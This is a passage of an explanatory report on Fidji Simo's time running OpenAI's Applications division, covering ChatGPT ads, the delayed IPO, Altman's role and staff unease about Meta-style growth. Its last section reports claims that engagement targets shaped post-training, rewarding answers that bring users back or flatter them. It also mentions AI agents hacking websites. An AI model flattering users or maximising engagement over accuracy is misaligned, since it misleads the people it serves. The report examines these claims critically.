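Applications no longer appears to exist as a unit. OpenAI dropped the name in March 2026, although Tokenfeed still listed Raji as chief technology officer of applications in May. Brockman then gathered the products into an organisation of his own, and in July several executives took over the rest of Simo's work. The teams still exist, but nobody holds a post that covers all of them.

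Most of Simo's work went to Brockman, not back to Altman. Brockman was already in charge of building data centres when Simo arrived. In May 2025 Altman had treated Compute and Applications as two jobs, and had hired Simo to run Applications. By August 2026 Brockman was running Compute and the largest part of what had been Applications.

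## How did the press and OpenAI's staff read the appointment?

Reporters mostly read the appointment as a clue to OpenAI's business plans. They expected advertising, a push for profit and a stock market listing, and some wondered whether Altman would eventually hand over the whole company. OpenAI has since put ads in ChatGPT, but it has not gone public, and Altman has kept his title. The staff's views are harder to tell because the only evidence is a few public welcomes and some anonymous complaints.

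### A step towards advertising

Axios' *OpenAI names Instacart's Fidji Simo to run business side* made the clearest prediction, that OpenAI was preparing to compete with Google and Meta for advertising. The article argued that OpenAI had promised faster revenue growth than subscriptions and sales to businesses would probably deliver, and that it had not yet tried advertising. It also cited Simo's experience. Sara Fischer of Axios called her the "product guru" behind the Facebook app and its advertising platform, and wrote that she had helped make Instacart one of the largest retail advertising businesses after giants such as Amazon and Walmart.

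This inference was reasonable, but Altman's own statements suggested otherwise. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads* reports that in 2024 he called a future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy "dystopian". In June 2025, a month after he announced Simo's appointment, he said that OpenAI had no current plans for ads. He still left room for them, since he used the phrase "a trust-destroying moment" for payment that changed ChatGPT's answers, not for advertising as such.

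Axios was right. Simo announced the ads on 16 January 2026, in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). They would appear in the free version and in Go, an $8-a-month subscription, but not in the more expensive subscriptions. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) dates the first American test to 9 February, nine months after the appointment and just under six months after Simo started work.

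Labeled ads appear below ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI chooses them by matching advertisers to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has clicked on or dismissed. It said it would not show ads to anyone it believed to be under 18, or near topics such as health and politics. It also promised that advertisers would not see conversations and that ads would not influence answers.

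By 31 August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertising had reached an annual run rate of $1 billion, about what Instacart was making from "advertising & other" when Simo announced her departure. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the total at 89 countries in October, with more than 100,000 advertisers since the launch. In early December Friar gave a run rate of $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the Christmas shopping season. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) noted that the higher figure followed Cyber Monday, a peak day for online shopping, and might not last. The $2 billion figure is probably the better guide, and it equals about 6 per cent of the $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI has projected for 2026, so advertising is still a small part of its income.

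Simo deserves some of the credit, though it is hard to say how much. She was at work for the planning, the announcement and the first eight weeks of the test, but most of the growth came after her leave began. OpenAI would probably have turned to advertising without her, since hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT for free.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* criticised the advertising policy, though not Simo's appointment. Drawing on the writer Alberto Romano, it argued that users cannot check OpenAI's promise about independent answers because they cannot see the training data or the later adjustments that might favour one product over another. It also questioned whether advertisers would settle for a labelled box when ChatGPT's appeal lies in the conversation itself, and cited Simo's remark that chatbots let people "go beyond static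 messages and links". In Simo's own, milder example, a user might see an ad and then ask it questions before buying, which would still bring the advertiser into the conversation.

VentureBeat (2025) instead predicted that the new division would bring more reliable products and better developer tools to companies that buy OpenAI's technology. OpenAI did move in that direction, but Simo's arrival may not have been the cause. Sizov (2026) reports in *Фіджі Сімо залишає посаду №2 в OpenAI* that OpenAI concentrated more on coding tools, where it trailed its rival Anthropic, after ChatGPT's growth slowed in late 2025 and the company missed its internal revenue targets.

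### Profit and a stock market listing

Some reporters treated advertising and a stock market listing as parts of one plan. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) described the ads as part of an effort to find new revenue sources before a possible initial public offering (IPO), a company's first public sale of shares.

The Wall Street Journal had connected Simo with a stock market listing from the start. Its May 2025 profile of her carried a headline about getting OpenAI to turn a profit, and reported that she would help the company prepare to go public "in the coming years". The profile's best evidence was a remark by Altman, which the technology writer M.G. Siegler quoted in *OpenAI's Second CEO Tasked With A Lot of First CEO Stuff*. At a recent all-hands meeting, Altman had suggested that once OpenAI was public, he would like Simo to lead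 the earnings calls in his place. On these calls, executives present the quarter's results and take questions from financial analysts, as Simo had done at Instacart since its listing in 2023.

OpenAI did prepare for a listing. Altman called an IPO the "most likely path" in the autumn of 2025, and on 8 June 2026 the company announced that it had filed confidential papers with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It said it was announcing the filing only because it expected a leak (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). Simo was already on leave and gave up her post a month later, so she never led an earnings call for OpenAI.

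The date then slipped. In August Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if it kept growing fast (CNBC, cited in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). On 11 September Altman ruled out going public in 2026, saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). AI agents had recently hacked several websites, and Altman said OpenAI needed to be free to make decisions that were not obviously good for its shareholders.

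Safety is probably not the whole explanation. According to Ma, the New York Times reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027, and that a major consideration was the listing of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, whose shares had jumped and then tumbled. OpenAI's finances had also become harder to present to investors. Dina wrote in August that its losses were widening and that Anthropic had just overtaken it in quarterly revenue.

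The latest estimate for OpenAI's IPO, from 1 December, is the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September the company had hoped for $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

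The Journal was right that OpenAI was preparing to go public, but the listing has taken longer than Simo's time in the job. It is too early to judge what the Journal said about profit, since OpenAI forecast in 2025 that it would first make a profit in 2029.

### How long would Altman stay?

The Information and Fortune both asked whether Altman was preparing to leave. The Information cited two unnamed people who said he had told them he was not interested in running the entire company. Kahn, relaying this in Fortune, wrote that Altman did not want to run all of OpenAI "for much longer". That is a stronger claim, because someone can be not interested in running a whole company and still intend to keep doing so for years.

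Kahn also explained why investors would care if Altman left. Josh Kushner of Thrive Capital and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank had both said that they put billions into OpenAI as much because they admired Altman's vision and ambition as because of its technology.

The Journal had reported that Simo would make a $300 billion company profitable and remake its internal culture, which Siegler thought sounded "more like a 'CEO' without the qualifier". He noted that when the chief executive doesn't lead the earnings calls, the finance chief most often does, and that an executive who takes over some of the business functions is normally the operating chief. OpenAI had a finance chief and an operating chief, and both would report to Simo.

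According to the Journal's profile, Altman had told associates that applications, infrastructure and research would each become a multitrillion-dollar business, and he planned to bring in a similarly experienced leader for infrastructure. On that view, Simo's title made sense as the first of several for the heads of future giant companies. Siegler could imagine Altman becoming chief executive of research alongside two other chief executives, or sitting above all three. He could also imagine Simo taking Altman's job.

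None of this happened. Altman put his cofounder Brockman in charge of infrastructure, and no outsider became its chief executive. Some people seem to have seen Simo as a possible successor to Altman until she left. Sizov wrote in July 2026 that many people had expected her to take on even more responsibility once OpenAI went public, but he did not name them, and more responsibility might not have meant Altman's job.

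Altman was still chief executive in September 2026, when he spoke to Fortune about the listing. He almost certainly still is in December, since a change would have been major news. The most direct attempt to remove him from OpenAI's leadership was Musk's lawsuit, which failed in May 2026 after a jury found that Musk had sued too late.

Altman did hand over much of the running of OpenAI, though, as The Information's sources had suggested he wanted to. Most of the work went to his cofounder, Brockman. In August 2026 Parekh, drawing on an article in The Verge, wrote that Brockman ran the company from day to day while Altman remained chief executive.

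### The fall in Instacart's shares

Instacart's investors were the first to react. Ghaffary and Metz reported that shares in its parent company, Maplebear, fell about 6 per cent before the market opened on 8 May. Few people trade at that hour, so prices can swing more than later in the day.

The fall in Instacart's stock probably reflects both Simo's reputation and the way the news came out. The stock had done well under her, and because of the leak, the company could not yet name a replacement. A planned announcement that introduced Chris Rogers as her successor might have gone better.

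It does not show how investors thought the appointment would affect OpenAI, which had no publicly traded shares. Kahn wrote at the time that their reaction was unclear. OpenAI's valuation later rose from $300 billion to $852 billion, but too much else changed at the company in that period to credit Simo with the increase.

### Public welcomes from colleagues

Several of Simo's future colleagues welcomed her on X. Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, called her "all signal. No noise" and the "highest integrity leader I know", in a post quoted by VentureBeat. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, wrote that the company "couldn't be luckier" to have Simo's experience and "warm leadership style".

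Rouch had worked at Meta, so she may well have been speaking from experience. But Heath listed her position, head of marketing, among those due to report to Simo, and few executives would express doubts about a new boss in public. Kalinowski had less obvious reason to flatter Simo, because hardware stayed under Altman, but a friendly post to a new colleague is still ordinary good manners. The welcomes show that some senior people were glad to have Simo, or at least willing to say so, but they are almost no evidence of what the other 3,000 or so employees thought.

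### The worry about becoming like Meta

Some employees were less enthusiastic, and Simo knew it. At her first all-hands meeting as CEO of Applications, in the summer of 2025, she brought up that she and many others at OpenAI had come from Meta. She said she had no interest in repeating her time there and wanted to do things differently. Two current employees described the meeting to The Information, which reported that her words did not reassure everyone.

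The Information searched LinkedIn and found about 630 people who listed OpenAI as their current employer and had previously worked at Meta, roughly a fifth of the staff. The former Meta employees had their own Slack channel. Besides Simo and Rouch, they included Vijaye Raji, Simo's chief technology officer, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the head of recruiting.

A count like this cannot show that OpenAI was copying Meta, because few companies have run products for billions of people, and one growing as fast as OpenAI would naturally hire from them. OpenAI's actions are stronger evidence. According to The Decoder's summary of The Information's article, current and former employees said that many of the company's recent projects resembled Meta's aggressive methods for gaining users. An internal task force surveyed staff on whether OpenAI was becoming "too much like Meta", and later asked whether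 it was "too much big tech".

The survey suggests the worry had spread well beyond a few people, since a company is unlikely to ask its staff about a complaint nobody is making. But without its answers, the survey does not show how many employees agreed.

The worry also predated Simo's appointment. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had opposed the company's intense focus on user growth, and this reportedly contributed to her departure in September 2024, eight months before Altman announced the hire. Simo also wasn't the only executive pushing for growth. When employees raised concerns about Sora, OpenAI's app for sharing AI-generated videos, Altman defended it and said there would always be a place for "fun, lighthearted content". Simo probably became a symbol of a change that was already under way, and her years at Facebook made it easy to see her that way.

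### Usage targets and the training of models

The most serious claim in The Information's article, as The Decoder summarised it, was that user-growth targets had begun to affect how OpenAI trained its models. The claim concerns post-training, the stage after a model has learned from vast amounts of text, when researchers adjust how it behaves with users, largely by rewarding some kinds of answer over others. If they reward answers that bring people back the next day, the model will learn to give more of those, whether or not they are accurate and helpful.

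At this stage, OpenAI was reportedly prioritizing measures of engagement, meaning how much and how often people used ChatGPT. The aim was for people to log in daily instead of weekly or monthly. Some employees objected.

Altman had kept the researchers who trained the models separate from Simo, who was responsible for ChatGPT's users and revenue. In principle, researchers could therefore judge a model by the quality of its answers and leave user numbers to her. But if they choose between two versions of a model by checking which one people return to more often, they are working towards Applications' goals even though they do not report to Simo. Safety Systems might not catch the problem, because a model that prolongs conversations slightly too much could pass every test for dangerous behaviour.

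There is a case for giving usage some weight, since people come back to a tool that works, and Altman had asked Chen in March 2025 to tie research and product closely together. But people also return to a chatbot that flatters them, so return visits are only partly a sign of quality.

The evidence for the claim is fairly weak. It comes from unnamed employees, and The Decoder pointed to one visible sign, which is that ChatGPT often ends an answer by suggesting several things to ask next. That fits the claim, but a model trained only to be helpful might do the same.

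OpenAI has made a general statement on the subject, though not in reply to The Information. In her January 2026 post on advertising, Simo wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and added that the company put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. OpenAI could keep the promise about time spent and still train its models to encourage daily visits, because someone who opens ChatGPT for one minute every morning counts as a daily user but adds almost nothing to the time spent. The post also said that OpenAI optimised answers for "what's most helpful to you", which comes closer to answering the charge. If that statement is accurate, usage targets should not be taking precedence over helpfulness in training.
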